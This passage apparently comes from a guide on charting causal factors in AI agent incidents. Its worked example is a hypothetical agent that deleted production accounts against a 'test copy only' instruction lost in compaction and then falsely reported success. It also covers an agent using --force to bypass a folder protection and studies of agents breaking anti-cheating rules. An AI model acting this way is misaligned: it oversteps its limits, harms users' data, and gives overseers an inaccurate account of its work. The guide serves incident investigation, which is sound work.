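For p = 0.99, this gives 69 steps. The best of the seven models, Qwen3-32B, fell below one half within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on. A constant rate could have produced the same result only if accuracy were about 95.5 per cent or lower from the first turn.

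The decline could have come from the context growing longer or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with no errors in the history, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as they raised the share of errors. They call this effect of errors *self-conditioning*, and larger models were no less prone to it.

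However, Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes did not affect recent models that generate written reasoning before they answer. Many current agents run on such models, so an investigator should not assume that an agent's earlier errors made later ones more likely.

The errors in the experiment also differ from those in most retries. The artificial histories contained wrong totals, which the model would have taken for its own earlier answers. A timeout, by contrast, is a failure of an outside system, and all five connection commands in the deletion log used the correct address. Self-conditioning therefore does not explain why the agent then proposed the production address.

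The design is probably more useful to investigators than the numbers. In reruns like those suggested for record 16, investigators can replace the failed attempts in the context with one failure or none. If the outputs hardly change, the contexts were similar enough to fold. If the outputs clearly change, the chart should show how the context built up.

### Four kinds of repetition

What a fold hides depends on what changed between attempts. Four cases are worth distinguishing, and the examples here are invented:

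| Repetition | Example | What folding hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical retry that changes nothing | Agent sends the same query to a server that is down | Other events in the interval, and the growth of the context |
| Retry that changes the outside system | Agent resends a payment because no confirmation arrived | How many payments went through |
| Retry whose error text alters the context for the next | An error message mentions an override, and the next command uses it | How and why the command changed |
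| Cycle between two plans | Agent loosens a setting to pass one test, then tightens it to pass another | The order of the plans and what caused each switch |

A retry after a timeout can look identical to the first attempt when it isn't, because a timeout shows only that no reply reached the harness in time. The request may never have arrived, or the outside system may have carried it out and the reply been lost. Both cases leave the same entry in the agent's log, so the investigator needs the outside system's records before concluding that nothing changed between attempts.

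Whether a repeated command does further harm depends largely on the command. Engineers call an operation *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting accounts that have been inactive for two years is close to idempotent, since hardly any would be left for a second command to delete. Creating an invoice is not, unless the billing system recognizes the second request as a repeat. An investigator who finds a series of retries should therefore ask the system's owner how it handles repeated requests.

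An error message can lead an agent to change its command before retrying. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder and the tool returns "Folder is protected; use --force to override". The agent retries with "--force" and succeeds. Charting this as "Agent made two attempts to delete folder" is accurate, but it omits that the second attempt bypassed a safeguard. It also omits the error message that probably led to the bypass, which someone at the company may have written years earlier for human users. Comparing the exact arguments of successive commands will reveal most of these cases.

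Even when an agent repeats the same command, the error text may affect what it does later. In the deletion log, the fifth command was identical to the first, and the agent proposed a different address only after the fifth timeout. By then, the model's input contained the failures only as a note in the summary.

When an agent cycles between plans, the investigator should treat one round of the cycle as the unit. If the agent tried plan A and plan B in turn ten times, the chart should have one box that reads "Agent alternated between A and B ten times". Separate boxes for "ten attempts at A" and "ten attempts at B" would suggest that the agent finished with one plan before it began the other. To find the repeating unit, the investigator can give each distinct command a letter and write out the run as a string, such as ABABAB. If plan B undoes plan A, the chart also has to show the reversal.

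Some apparent cycles are chains that keep getting deeper without returning to an earlier step. Wang and colleagues describe agents that keep delegating a task to sub-agents until the run reaches a limit on depth or time. The chart should show this as a chain of assignments, with the first assignment, the number of levels and the limit that ended the run. Wang and colleagues also mention agents that become trapped in loops of reasoning with no clear end. Such a loop may contain no tool calls, and its only external effects may be delay and cost.

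### A rule for folding

A workable rule for agent logs, offered here as a proposal, has four parts:

1. Fold only consecutive attempts by the same actor that had the same preconditions and the same effects.
2. Write the number of attempts and the time interval in the box.
3. Draw the first attempt, the last attempt and any attempt at which a condition changed as separate boxes.
4. Keep one row for each attempt in the evidence matrix.

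The first attempt shows what started the series and the last shows what ended it, so each gets its own box. Folding the attempts between them into one box doesn't reduce the number of boxes for a series of three or fewer, but it reduces a series of 500 to three boxes if nothing changed in the middle. "The same preconditions" has to exclude the growth of the context, because otherwise no two attempts would qualify. The investigator should therefore check that growth separately.

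As an exception, the investigator can fold a series of repetitions whose effects add up, even if their preconditions differ slightly. For example, the Climate Orbiter's trajectory error was slightly different at each manoeuvre. Each attempt must have worked in the same way, and an oval must give the accumulated quantity at the beginning and end of the series.

Under this rule, a chart of the Savannah River incident would show the first attempt, the removal of the alarm from scan and the last attempt before midnight as separate events. The phone call would go in time order, between the folded attempts and that last attempt. The night operator's two attempts would stay apart from the other seven because a different person made them.

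### The five timeouts

The five connection commands in records 5–14 of the deletion log are identical. The user's restriction and the labels for both addresses were in the context for all five, and no approval, change of settings or other event falls between them. The three attempts in the middle therefore qualify for folding:

| Key | Time | Text in the box | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E5 | 09:00:20 | Agent issued command to connect to 10.0.4.12 | Rectangle |
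| E6 | 09:00:50 | Harness returned "Timed out after 30 seconds" | Rectangle |
| E7–12 | 09:00:54–09:02:33 | Agent made three more attempts to connect to 10.0.4.12 | Rectangle |
| C7–12 | 09:00:54–09:02:33 | Each attempt timed out after 30 seconds | Oval |
| E13 | 09:02:38 | Agent issued fifth command to connect to 10.0.4.12 | Rectangle |
| E14 | 09:03:08 | Harness returned "Timed out after 30 seconds" | Rectangle |

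Folding reduces ten boxes to six. The repeated result goes in the oval, as it does on the Savannah River chart, so the folded rectangle needs only one subject and one verb. For a manager's summary, the team could fold all five attempts into one box, since the compaction that follows already has a separate box.

The harness compacted the context two seconds after the fifth timeout, and the retries may have contributed. Every retry adds text, so a long enough series can trigger a compaction by itself. Comparing the number of input tokens at records 5 and 13 would show how much the retries added. They probably added little, since a timeout message is short and the configuration file was long. If an agent's tools return several pages of error text on each failure, the retries might well be the reason the user's instructions dropped out of the context.

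Now suppose that the five commands had been requests to create an invoice for one customer, with the same times and the same five timeouts. The company's billing system has its own log:

| Attempt | Agent's log | Billing system's log | Boxes on the chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Timed out | Created invoice 701 | Command, creation of invoice, timeout |
| 2 | Timed out | No request received | Command, timeout |
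| 3 | Timed out | Created invoice 702, a duplicate of 701 | Command, creation of duplicate, timeout |
| 4 | Timed out | No request received | Command, timeout |
| 5 | Timed out | No request received | Command, timeout |

This version needs all 12 boxes. The third attempt needs its own box because it changed the billing system. Attempts 2 and 4 are alike, but they can't share a box because the duplicate came between them. The loss event is the creation of invoice 702, and combining the middle three attempts would have hidden it in a box labelled as a series of failures.

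An investigator can't apply the rule from the agent's log alone, because the log doesn't show the difference. Leaving the attempts unrolled on the working chart is safer until the other system's records arrive. If there are too many to draw, the folded rectangle can still be solid, because it records only that the agent made the attempts. Any oval for the claim that the attempts had no effect should have a dashed outline.

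### How often agents repeat themselves

Repetition is common in agent logs, but the available figures give little indication of how often it does harm. The usual starting point is MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2025. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers analysed more than 200 logs from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. Specification problems accounted for about 42 per cent of the failures, misalignment between agents for 37 per cent and task verification for 21 per cent. The specification group includes "step repetition", in which an agent repeats earlier steps without making progress.

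*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same classification to agents that carry out investigations, and finds that step repetition is the most common failure for every model tested. It gives an overall share of 15.7 per cent, which matches the MAST figure exactly and may not be a separate measurement.

With Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones. The paper suggests that some repetition may be a natural part of exploration. It counts 36 instances of repetition for this model, and if each instance is one run, there were only 51 to 61 runs, so the 12-point gap could easily be chance. The figures therefore do not show that repetition helps, but they are a good reason not to treat a repeated step as a sign of failure.

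There is less evidence from real deployments. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* refers to a catalogue of 63 documented production incidents, including runaway loops and retries without a limit. Because the catalogue only covers failures, it can't show how many agents looped without causing trouble.

None of these figures separates a harmless identical retry from one that creates a duplicate invoice. A company can get a more useful baseline from its own logs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* also uses a *tool repetition rate*, the percentage of tool calls that duplicate earlier ones. An investigator can calculate this rate for the incident and for a sample of the agent's ordinary runs. If the agent often sends the same command five times and still finishes its work without trouble, the repetition by itself explains little. A much higher rate than usual is a good reason to unroll the series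 and look for what changed.

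## Charting self-correction, rollback and lost context

Unlike a retry, which repeats an earlier step, a correction seems to reverse one. Suppose an agent switches off a nightly backup to speed up a slow disk, writes that this was a mistake, and switches the backup on again. An arrow back to the box before the mistake would be misleading, because the correction happens later and may not restore the earlier state. If the agent made the correction after the backup was due, the company has no backup for that night.

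The investigator should draw the correction as a new event to the right of the error, and check what remains of the error. As with a retry, the full state rarely returns to what it was. Even if the outside system is fully repaired, the agent's context normally still contains the error and the correction.

A correction usually needs more than one box. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 logs of agents doing web and desktop tasks. For each error, they recorded the step at which it began, the step at which the agent's output or actions first showed that it had identified the error, and the step at which the log showed a fix. In one run, an agent looking for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It first showed signs of recognizing the error at step 5 but did not reopen the airline's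 site until step 8. Steps 5 and 8 need separate boxes because acknowledging an error does not fix it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that models that caught their own error often repeated it.

Duan and colleagues found no recognition step in 172 of the 725 errors that agents fixed. They describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages and then selects the right product. No evidence would support a box reading "Agent noticed its mistake", so the chart should show only the switching and the selection.

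### Four combinations of restored state

Some harnesses save *checkpoints*, copies of part of an agent's state, and can later *roll back* to one. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 such systems by what they restore. Some restore the harness's own records, such as the conversation, some restore project files, and some restore a whole virtual machine with its running programs. The coding agent Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. A rollback generally does not restore anything outside the agent system, such as a mailbox or a payment service.

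This gives four combinations, shown here with invented examples:

| Outside system | Context | Example | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restored | Restored | User rolls back both the files and the conversation after a bad edit | Whether anyone used the bad files in the meantime |
| Restored | Not restored | User rolls back the files but keeps the conversation about the edit | Which statements in the context no longer match the files |
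| Not restored | Restored | Agent sends an e-mail, and the harness then crashes and reloads a checkpoint from before the e-mail | Whether the agent sent it again |
| Not restored | Not restored | Agent pays the wrong supplier and asks a person to recover the money | Whether later outputs took the mistake into account |

The two mixed cases are the most likely to mislead an investigator, because each part of the state can be genuine even though the combination never existed before. Wu, Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a project and then runs a scan, which the files pass. If a rollback restores the files from before the clean-up but leaves the scan result in the context, the agent may release the infected project as safe. The scan result is genuine, but it applies to the cleaned files. The chart needs two solid ovals side by side, one for the malware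 in the project and one for the scan result in the context, with the rollback as the event that combined them.

An error can also keep influencing the model after somebody has repaired the files. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models incorrect solutions to problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, and asked them to check these solutions before solving the problems. Performance typically dropped by 10 to 20 per cent compared with a clean start, and telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. The strongest models' performance dropped less. For example, GPT-5's accuracy on one set of contest problems fell from 87.5 to 81.7 per cent.

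These were all reasoning models, so the result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Sinha and colleagues that earlier mistakes did not affect such models. The tasks may explain the difference, because a full solution contains a method the model can imitate and a wrong running total does not. In one number puzzle, the new answers resembled the wrong solution's structure more than answers from a clean start did. Neither experiment used real agent incidents. After a file-only rollback, the investigator can safely draw an oval for the old error in the context, but needs reruns to show that the error affected later outputs.

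In the opposite case, the agent has sent an e-mail and the restored context contains no record of it. The model may then generate the request again, possibly in different words. *ACRFence* (2026) reports tests in which agents produced different tool calls after a restore, which bypassed software meant to catch duplicates. An investigator who searches only for identical commands could also miss the second e-mail. If the harness also rolled back its stored conversation, the first e-mail may be missing from the agent's log, and only the mail server will have a record of it. The chart should show the first e-mail, the restore and the second e-mail in that order, with an oval after the restore reading "Context contained no record of first e-mail".

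*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that payments, messages and deletions in other people's systems often have no literal undo. A refund or an apology is then a further event with its own effects. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers provide any rollback mechanism.

### Errors corrected before the loss

An agent may make and correct dozens of small mistakes during a long run, and most of them don't belong on the finished chart. The proposed rule is to keep a corrected error on the chart if it left behind a file, a permission, a changed setting or misleading text. Otherwise, the investigator should move it to the evidence matrix and note how the team confirmed that nothing remained.

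Suppose an agent can't write to a folder, so it gives every user access and creates a test file. It then finds that it had the wrong folder and deletes the test file. The file can go in the matrix, but the permission stays on the chart if the folder is still open when the loss occurs. Misleading text is easier to overlook. If the agent wrote "backups verified" in a notes file and later found that the backups were incomplete, rerunning the backups does not correct the note, and a later session may load it.

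An investigator should not treat a finished task as evidence that an error was corrected. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated customer service, office and personal apps. They restored the state just after each error and had other agents continue from there, in 5,760 runs across 12 models. In one of the three test environments, 84 runs passed the original task's checks, but 40 of these left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

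Corrections can also fail to last. When Dokme and colleagues gave agents a repair plan in another environment, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error later undid the correction. The investigator should check the state just before the loss event as well as just after the correction. If the error came back, the chart needs a new box for it. Duan and colleagues similarly treat failed fixes as part of the original error, but count a recurrence after a verified fix as a new error.

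### How reliably agents correct themselves

Published correction rates vary widely because researchers count different things. In the logs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents fixed 52 per cent of 1,403 errors. The median fix took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, and the slowest took 78. In *SecondChance*, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered from only 16 per cent of the errors without help. Telling it that an error had occurred, or where, barely changed that rate, but giving it a repair plan raised the rate to 27 per cent.

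Part of the gap comes from how *SecondChance* defined a full recovery. The agent had to correct the error, damage nothing else, finish the task and, if there was a user, tell them about the error. Some of the errors were impossible to fix. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 54 per cent of the errors that had a known fix in the two environments where it ran.

The errors also differed. A wrong click on a web page usually produces a page that looks wrong, but many errors in *SecondChance* were silent. For instance, switching on roaming for the wrong phone line returns a success message. The account deletion was closer to these silent errors, although its success message happened to include the host's name.

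Where the error appears in the context may matter too. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier answer. Across 14 models that do not generate extended reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5 per cent lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap, so the models often could correct it. Reasoning models probably do better, since their training data contain far more corrections. Investigators therefore have reason to record what new text arrived just before a correction. In the deletion log, that text was the host name, which the harness returned in record 22, one record before the agent identified the database as production.

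### Compaction, restarts and hand-overs

A break in the context does on a chart what a shift change does in a factory: it ends one set of conditions and begins another. Each break should therefore be an event, with the harness or a person as its subject. The older guides have no symbol for the end of a condition, so the ovals have to give the range of steps. For the instruction in the deletion log that was present at record 1 and absent at record 16, the layout is as follows:

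| Part of the chart | Before the break | Break | After the break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovals | C1: Context contained "test copy only" (records 2–13) | None | C15b: Context contained no restriction to test copy (records 16–26), dashed |
| Primary line | E1 → … → E14 | E15: Harness replaced user's request and records 2–14 with a summary | E16 → E17 → … → E22a |
| Arrows to and from ovals | E1 to C1 | E15 to C15b | C15b to E16 |

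The chart should not have a box reading "Agent forgot restriction", because that would hide when the change happened and where it came from. It also should not have one reading "Agent failed to check summary", because at record 16 the model had nothing to compare the summary with. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that nobody can detect errors in a summary from the compacted context alone.

E15 may be two events, because many harnesses have the model write the summary and then replace the old context with it. If this happened here, "test copy only" was still in the model's input when it wrote a summary without those words, and the log is missing a model output between records 14 and 15. The investigator should obtain the prompt for that summary. If it included an instruction to keep the user's restrictions, the model left one out despite the instruction. If it didn't, the fault is in the prompt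 and is simpler to fix.

The harness also affects what survives. The harness in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt and the latest action with its result, and adds the summary. With that design, "test copy only" would have stayed in the context after record 15, but the labels for the two addresses would still have been lost. The agent might still have connected to production, because it would have had no way to tell which address the restriction applied to.

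A restart ends every condition that depended on the old context, except those based on text the harness reloads, such as the standing instructions. It usually leaves files, permissions and background jobs as they were, so a restarted agent may still have access that somebody granted for a task no longer in its context.

When one session or agent hands over to another, a note may be the only link between them. The chart needs one event for writing the note and another for loading it, because the note can't affect the second session until the harness loads it. Compaction can closely resemble a hand-over. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt that the coding tool Codex CLI uses to request "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". In either case, the investigator should compare the note or summary with the original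 line by line.

Rolling back the context can restore an old condition. If somebody had returned the deletion agent's conversation to its state at record 13, "test copy only" would have been in the input again, and the oval would have needed two ranges.

An instruction can also lose influence while it is still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from compaction, which deletes the text. The instruction's oval ends if the text is deleted but continues if the text is still there but far back. A claim that context length weakened the instruction needs a dashed outline until reruns with a shorter context support it.

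### How often instructions survive a summary

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a case much like the deletion. They asked an agent running on the model gpt-oss-120b to suggest e-mails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted e-mails after compaction in 30 of them.

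The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted e-mails in 2 of those sessions (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37 per cent). The missing text clearly mattered, but most sessions without it ended harmlessly, and deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions when the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations, research logs and tool-use logs. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of them. Much of the material came from unrelated conversations joined together, which may have made the instructions look less relevant than they would in a real session. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of 126 restrictions that users had actually written in software projects.

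Other results are less bleak. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81 per cent of 269 user constraints. The losses were very uneven:

| Kind of constraint | Share lost |
| --- | --- |
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

An agent can often recover what it was building by rereading its files, but a restriction such as "test copy only" may exist only in the user's message.

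Repeated compaction makes summaries omit more constraints. Salle and colleagues also gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. Omissions varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73. An investigator should therefore identify the exact model that wrote the summary and compare every summary in the run, since the restriction may have dropped out several compactions before the incident.

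The same experiment shows why the order of events matters. Some agents did break the rules, but they had started before the first compaction, so the missing text could not explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may instead make a model less likely to restate it.

Keeping every word in the context is not ideal either. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that a model did better when its context held only the most recent turns, because this removed its earlier mistakes. That task needed nothing from older turns, but the deletion task needed the user's first message.

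### Corrections after the loss: records 23–26

A correction after the loss is part of the response, which DOE allows on the chart if the response was poor. The correction doesn't change the loss event. Each repair attempt goes to the right of that event, with ovals for any harm that remained and any new harm the repair caused. For example, restoring from a backup can overwrite newer data.

The last four records of the deletion log become these boxes:

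| Key | Time or steps | Text in the box | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E23 | 09:03:34 | Agent generated statement that accounts-prod is the production database | Rectangle |
| E24 | 09:03:41 | Agent issued command to restore deleted accounts from latest backup | Rectangle |
| E25a | 09:03:41–09:05:02 | Production database restored 3,950 accounts | Dashed rectangle |
| E25b | 09:05:02 | Harness returned "3,950 accounts restored" to model | Rectangle |
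| C25a | From 09:05:02; end unknown | 230 of the deleted accounts were missing from production | Oval |
| C25b | Record 26 | Context contained numbers of accounts deleted and restored | Oval |
| E26 | 09:05:09 | Agent reported to user that task had succeeded | Rectangle |
| C26 | From 09:05:09 | Report did not mention the missing accounts | Oval |

E25a stays dashed until the database's own log confirms the restore. The omission from the report is a condition, because an event has to be something that happened.

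C25b is the most informative oval in the table. The harness had returned both figures after the compaction, so the input for record 26 contained enough to work out that 230 accounts were missing. Lost context may explain why the agent connected to production, but it does not explain why its report was wrong. The report was also wrong about the task, because the user wanted the accounts deleted from the test copy, which the agent never reached.

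This kind of silence is common in tests. In the customer-service part of *SecondChance*, when models had no repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74 per cent of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6 per cent. Models can also acknowledge an error without fixing it. When gpt-oss-20b had a plan, it acknowledged the error in 61 per cent of its runs and corrected it in none.

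The restore gives the investigators another lead. The summary contained no instruction to work only on the test copy, yet the agent tried to reverse the deletion as soon as it had the host name. This may have been because of the model's training, or because the standing instructions, which survived the compaction, contained a warning about production. The exact input for record 16 would also help to settle this.

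Second, the missing accounts are odd because any recent, complete backup should have contained all 4,180, since an account inactive for two years must be at least two years old. The backup may have been incomplete, the database may have rejected some records, or the query may also have matched new accounts with no recorded activity. The list of missing accounts should help show which of these happened.

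The chart should also give the backup's expiry date. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 errors step by step to find out when each became impossible to fix. They could establish the exact point for nine errors, and each time it was the mistaken action itself. Another 14 were still fixable at the end of the run. The 230 accounts may have been recoverable at 09:05:09 if another copy contained them. If the false report kept the user from checking before the company deleted that copy on schedule, it made the loss permanent.

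## Deciding which events and conditions are causal factors

The working chart of the deletion now covers all 26 records, but it doesn't yet show which boxes were major contributors. The guides define a causal factor in similar words but use different tests for it, and the choice of test affects which boxes get marked.

### The tests in the guides

Armstrong and colleagues define causal factors as items that, "if eliminated, would have prevented or reduced the effects of the incident". They write that there is "no set method" for developing a chart, and they leave the choice of causal factors largely to judgement.

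NERC gives a more definite procedure. The investigator starts with the box just before the loss event and works backwards, asking whether the loss would have occurred without each box. If so, the box is apparently not causal, and the investigator records the reason in the evidence matrix. If not, the investigator asks whether the event was intended and had the expected outcome. The investigator sets aside an event that meets both conditions. Any other event is "significant", and the investigator looks for whatever allowed it, such as poor instructions or a condition nobody was responsible for. The significant events and the things that allowed them are the causal factors.

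NERC's second question rules out the user's request (E1) as a causal factor. Without that request the agent would have deleted nothing, but asking for a clean-up of a test copy is ordinary work. The question does not rule out the compaction (E15), because the harness shortened the context as intended but also dropped the restriction. The agent's own outputs have to be judged against an outside standard, since no record shows what a model "intended". The user's request is the obvious standard, and the connection to production deviated from it.

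DOE describes the chart as showing the events and conditions "necessary and sufficient for an incident to occur". Its formal definition of a causal factor is looser, and also includes anything that significantly influenced how severe the incident was. This matters for the incomplete restore in the deletion log:

| Item | NERC | Armstrong and colleagues | DOE's definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
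| User's request | Not significant, because it was normal work | Causal | Causal |
| Count of accounts | Not causal | Not causal | Not causal |
| Credentials for production | Causal | Causal | Causal |
| Incomplete restore | Not causal, because the deletion had already occurred | Causal, because a full restore would have reduced the loss | Causal, because it affected severity |

A team that wants to fix its backups should therefore use one of the broader definitions or treat the 230 missing accounts as a separate loss event.

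ABS Group's short guide, *Procedure for Creating a Causal Factor Chart*, treats sufficiency and necessity as separate checks. The investigator works back from the loss in small steps and asks four questions at each step. What were the most immediate causes? Would those causes *always* produce the event? Which safeguards should have prevented it, and were any missing? Could anything else have caused it? The investigator tests necessity in a later, separate step, but the guide doesn't explain how.

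In ABS Group's example, Ron Fryer drives to work in the rain, hits a patch of water and wrecks his car. Wet roads don't always cause wrecks, so the chart needs steps between the water and the wreck. The finished chart adds that the car hydroplaned, which was inferred rather than taken from anyone's statement, and that it hit a telephone pole. It also includes the question of whether the pole was far enough from the road, which is the kind of issue the safeguard question should uncover.

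For the database in the deletion log, the investigator can ask whether the causes would always lead to the event. A valid delete command, an open connection and credentials that permit deletion will almost always delete the rows, so the chart needs no further cause between the command and the loss. The model's outputs can vary, so for the model the investigator can only ask how often the causes would lead to the event.

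### The counterfactual test

NERC's first question is an informal version of what philosophers call a counterfactual test. Chris Johnson states it more exactly in the Glasgow chapter. If A and B are states or events, A is a necessary causal factor of B if and only if B would not have occurred had A not occurred. In the notation of the philosopher David Lewis, on whose work Johnson draws, this is

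¬A □→ ¬B

where ¬ means "not" and the boxed arrow means "if it had been the case that …, then it would have been the case that …".

Johnson combines this with the philosopher J. L. Mackie's idea of *singular causality*, in which a causal claim concerns only one incident. A hacker could also have deleted the accounts, but no hacker did, so that possibility doesn't affect whether the credentials were a causal factor on 3 March. Identifying a root cause requires a more general claim about what could threaten the system in future.

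The test is easy to apply to ordinary software. If the agent's credentials had not permitted deletion on production, the database would have rejected the command. The investigator can mark the credentials (C22) as a causal factor without an experiment if they can confirm from the company's access records how the permission worked.

Several factors can pass the test at once. In Johnson's example, a gas accident in Allentown, Pennsylvania, might not have happened if the gas line had had an excess flow valve, or if workers had followed proper excavation procedures. The test gives no reason to call either of these the "primary" cause. This matters little for an ECF chart, because analysts can mark as many factors as necessary. A more serious problem arises when the test excludes a factor that clearly contributed.

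### When removing one event changes nothing

By the counterfactual test, none of the five timeouts was a causal factor on its own. If the agent had skipped any one attempt, the other four would still have failed, and it would most likely have tried the second address anyway. But if the test database had been working, the agent would probably never have tried production.

The test can go wrong like this in two standard ways. In *overdetermination*, more causes are present than the outcome needed, so removing one still leaves enough. In *pre-emption*, one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause that would otherwise have produced it. The timeouts may involve both. If four failures were enough for the switch, five overdetermined it. If five were needed, removing the third might have led the agent to make a replacement attempt.

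Pre-emption is common in computer systems because so much work runs on a schedule. Suppose an agent deletes a folder at 09:03, and a clean-up job would have deleted it at 09:10 anyway. The agent's command apparently fails the test, because the folder would have been lost without it. It seems best to resolve this by following the chain that actually occurred. The chart has a complete path from the agent's command to the deletion and none from the clean-up job, which had nothing left to delete. The investigator could instead describe the loss more exactly, as the deletion of the folder *at 09:03*. But if applied strictly, this description would make anything that delayed the command by a second a cause of the deletion.

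The investigator also has to say what would have happened in place of the event. "Without the third timeout" could mean that the agent made no third attempt, in which case little changes. It could also mean that the third attempt succeeded, in which case the agent would have connected to the test database and probably deleted the right accounts. A team can argue for a long time without noticing that its members are assuming different replacements. The evidence matrix should state the replacement in words.

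For a series of similar events, the following procedure is a reasonable proposal:

1. Test each event singly.
2. If none passes, test the whole group, and state what replaces it.
3. If the group passes, remove members that make no difference, until removing any more would make the group fail.
4. Look for one condition behind the whole group, and test that as well.

The third step is needed because a group can pass while containing irrelevant boxes. For example, "the five timeouts and the count of accounts" also passes, but only because of the timeouts. The 19 boxes from the first twelve records alone form 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 non-empty groups, which is too many to test, so the investigator has to choose groups by looking for events that could have substituted for one another.

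For the timeouts, the fourth step gives the most useful answer. The single condition "Test database was unreachable" explains all five failures and passes the counterfactual test without needing a group, so it should be marked instead of any individual attempt. It also gives the company something to investigate, because the agent's log contains no explanation of why the database was down.

### Testing a condition by running the agent again

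Reasoning alone won't settle whether the missing restriction (C15b) was a causal factor, because that depends on what the model would have generated with "test copy only" in its input. The reruns already suggested for record 16 can provide evidence. The team would:

1. Rebuild the exact input for record 16, and obtain the same model version and settings.
2. Put a copy of the production database behind 10.0.4.20, with its contents as they were before the deletion, and keep 10.0.4.12 unreachable.
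3. Write a second version of the input that differs only in having "test copy only" in the summary.
4. Run each version 20 times in random order, resetting everything between runs, with a limit on steps that the team fixes beforehand.
5. Count the runs in which the agent deletes accounts from the copy of production.

Assume that the exact input confirmed C15b, and that the reruns came out as follows. The numbers are invented.

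| Summary given to the model | Deleted production accounts | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As it was | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| With restriction restored | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The rates are 45 and 10 per cent, a difference of 35 percentage points. With so few runs, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. A 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by Newcombe's method, which suits small samples, runs from about 7 to 57 points.

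Fisher's exact test asks how easily chance could produce a split this uneven. Suppose the restriction made no difference, and 11 of the 40 runs were going to end in deletion whichever summary they received. The probability that exactly *k* of those 11 fall in the first group is

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 11 − k) / C(40, 11)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Adding the values for k = 9, 10 and 11 gives 35,775,480 / 2,311,801,440, or about 0.0155. An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.03.

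That is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the missing words made deletion more likely. If one of the nine deletions had not happened, the p-value would have been 0.065. With 100 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 23 to 46 points, so a team should do more runs if it can. It should also decide in advance which conditions to test. If it tries ten conditions that make no difference, there is up to a 40 per cent chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05.

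The reruns also show that the missing restriction was not sufficient to cause a deletion, since 11 runs without it ended harmlessly. It was not necessary for every deletion either, since two occurred with the restriction in place, possibly because the restored summary still had no labels on the two addresses. A fuller experiment would have four versions, with the restriction and the labels each present or absent. If restoring either one alone made no difference but restoring both did, the two omissions would be a case of overdetermination, which testing one condition at a time would have missed.

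The experiment can't show for certain whether the missing restriction caused the deletion on 3 March. Nobody can repeat that run with its random choices held fixed and only the summary changed, because a different input gives the model different probabilities to choose from. But if 45 per cent of runs delete accounts without the restriction and only 10 per cent do with it restored, then at most 10 of those 45 percentage points can be runs that would have deleted the accounts either way. Taking both rates at face value, though they are uncertain, the missing restriction made the difference in at least seven of every nine deletions that occurred without it. The 3 March deletion was probably one of these.

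After a result like this, the investigator can mark C15b as a causal factor, put both rates in the matrix, and describe its role on 3 March as probable. The experiment does not support the stronger entry "Missing restriction caused deletion" on the chart.

### Reruns that differ from the original

The provider may have replaced the model by the time the investigation starts. Reruns on the new version test a different system, even if it has nearly the same name. If the old version is no longer available, the team should first run the new one with the original summary. If it deletes nothing in 20 runs, the team can't use it to tell whether the restriction would have helped, because there are no deletions to prevent. If it deletes accounts at a similar rate, it's worth comparing runs with and without the restriction, but any conclusion about the old version remains an inference.

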